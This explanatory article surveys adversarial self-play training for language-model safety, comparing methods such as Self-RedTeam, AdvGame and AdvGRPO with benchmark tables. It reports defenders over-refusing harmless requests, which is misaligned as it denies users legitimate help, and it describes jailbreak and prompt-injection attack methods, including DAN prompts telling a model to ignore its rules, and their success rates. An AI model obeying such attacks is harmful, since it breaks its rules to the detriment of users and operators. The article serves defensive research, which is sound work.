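In adversarial training for language models, an attacker model writes prompts meant to make a defender model break its rules, and a judge model scores the result. The attack may be a jailbreak, which disguises a forbidden request, or a prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the defender reads while doing a task.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose the judge gives a plain refusal zero and a harmful answer a negative score. The defender can always refuse, so at equilibrium it averages at least zero. This holds for every prompt, because the attacker would use any prompt that made the defender average less than its equilibrium result.

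This guarantee covers only averages, as *MAGIC* (2026) points out. If a good answer scores +1 and a harmful one −1, a defender that answers one prompt well nine times and harmfully once still averages 0.8. For a game in which the defender moves second, *MAGIC* proves the stronger result that every answer the defender might give at equilibrium is safe. Both results define safety by the judge's score, and nobody can check whether two trained language models have reached an equilibrium.

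In Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender replies. Both earn extra rewards for following a format, and the attacker also earns one for preserving the request's intent, so the game used in training isn't exactly zero-sum.

The table compares defenders trained from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The attack columns show how often disguised harmful requests from three benchmarks succeeded. The last column shows how often a judge preferred each defender's answers to GPT-4o's on ordinary requests.

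| Training | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks, plus ordinary examples | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary examples | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 38.1% |
| Self-play only | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 21.0% |

Self-play with ordinary examples had its largest advantage over training on fixed attacks when tested on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests. On DAN, a collection of prompts that tell a model to ignore its rules, it had no advantage. Dropping the ordinary examples made the model safer but a much worse assistant.

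Liu and colleagues also checked whether the defender had only learned to score well with its particular judge. They trained a smaller model with a different judge and scored it with the original one. It did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than a model trained with the original judge, which suggests that the gains don't come from one judge's quirks, although both judges could make the same mistakes.

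### The defender has to stay useful

A defender that refuses every request is safe but useless, so training must also reward it for answering harmless ones. The defender sees the prompt but not the intention behind it. An attacker can make harmful and harmless requests look alike, as with a bluff in poker, and the best reply then depends on how common each kind is.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2025) argues that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. An attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good refusal. In the paper's method, AdvGame, the attacker wins if the defender answers a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The judge, a language model, compares two responses instead of scoring each one, because such models are better at choosing between answers than at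 scoring them consistently.

AdvGame also uses separate attacker and defender models, since a model that can write harmful attacks is unsafe as a defender. A penalty keeps each close to a reference model, much as regularized self-play does. Paulus and colleagues show that this game has a single equilibrium if the policies are tables, but the result doesn't cover neural networks.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, compared these methods with their own, AdvGRPO, which trains the attacker first and then updates the two models in turn. All the defenders started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

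| Defender | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

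AdvGame was the safest, but it refused almost one in five harmless requests that looked harmful. AdvGRPO kept answering those, although the version with the larger attacker answered only 88.8% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests, compared with AdvGame's 94.4%. The ranking also depends on who ran the baseline. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the Self-RedTeam figures, including a DAN success rate of 36.6%, from Paulus and colleagues' tests, whereas Liu and colleagues report 22.2% for their own model of this size.

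Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a stronger attacker produced a safer defender. Without a head start, the attacker lost too easily and the defender learned less, a problem known in coevolution as disengagement. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against that defender 32% of the time, compared with 22% when the attacker had a head start, though results varied widely over three runs.

### Attackers from outside training

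Prompts are open-ended text, so nobody can calculate a best response to a language model. An attack success rate shows only what one set of attacks achieved. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested Self-RedTeam with three automated methods that adapt their prompts to the target:

| Attack on the 14-billion model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, which refines a single prompt | 21.8% | 10.8% |
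| AutoDAN, which searches for effective prompts | 17.0% | 10.5% |
| X-Teaming, which plans a whole conversation | 76% | 66% |

Self-play roughly halved the success of PAIR, but an attacker with several turns still succeeded two times in three. These methods don't train a new attacker against the finished defender, as exploiter tests in games do. Bullwinkel and colleagues had a suitable attacker, whose conversational version succeeded on about 90% of requests against GPT-4.1 and on 82% to 93% against three models it hadn't trained on. But they tested their own defenders on collections of prompts, so it isn't known how those defenders would fare against an attacker trained to beat them.

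A single attacker may also train the defender on too narrow a range of attacks. AdvGRPO's attackers settled on a few ways of framing a request, which may explain the defender's weakness on DAN. Two methods for keeping the attacker's word choices random didn't fix this, because varied wording can express the same strategy. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 86% of the attacks from an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic, while no tactic exceeded 30% with self-play.

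Training with a population is one possible remedy. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) applied PSRO to attacker models, and *CoER* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, keeps a population of earlier versions during training. To show that adapting attackers help, researchers also need a baseline defender trained against a fixed attacker. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains agents that use software tools, includes this baseline.

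OpenAI has run the largest published effort of this kind. The Hacker News (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-Red, an attacker that trains by self-play alongside a varied set of defender models. OpenAI reports that training GPT-Red used as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs, and that it then used GPT-Red to train its products. On OpenAI's hardest direct prompt-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

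That is OpenAI's own measurement, and the two products may differ in ways other than their training against GPT-Red, so the sixfold drop doesn't isolate the effect of self-play. *GPT-Red* (2026) attributes robustness to scaling the attacker's search for each attack, the self-play computation, and the range of training scenarios together. It also acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that take several turns, use images or other media, or seek content that OpenAI's policies forbid.
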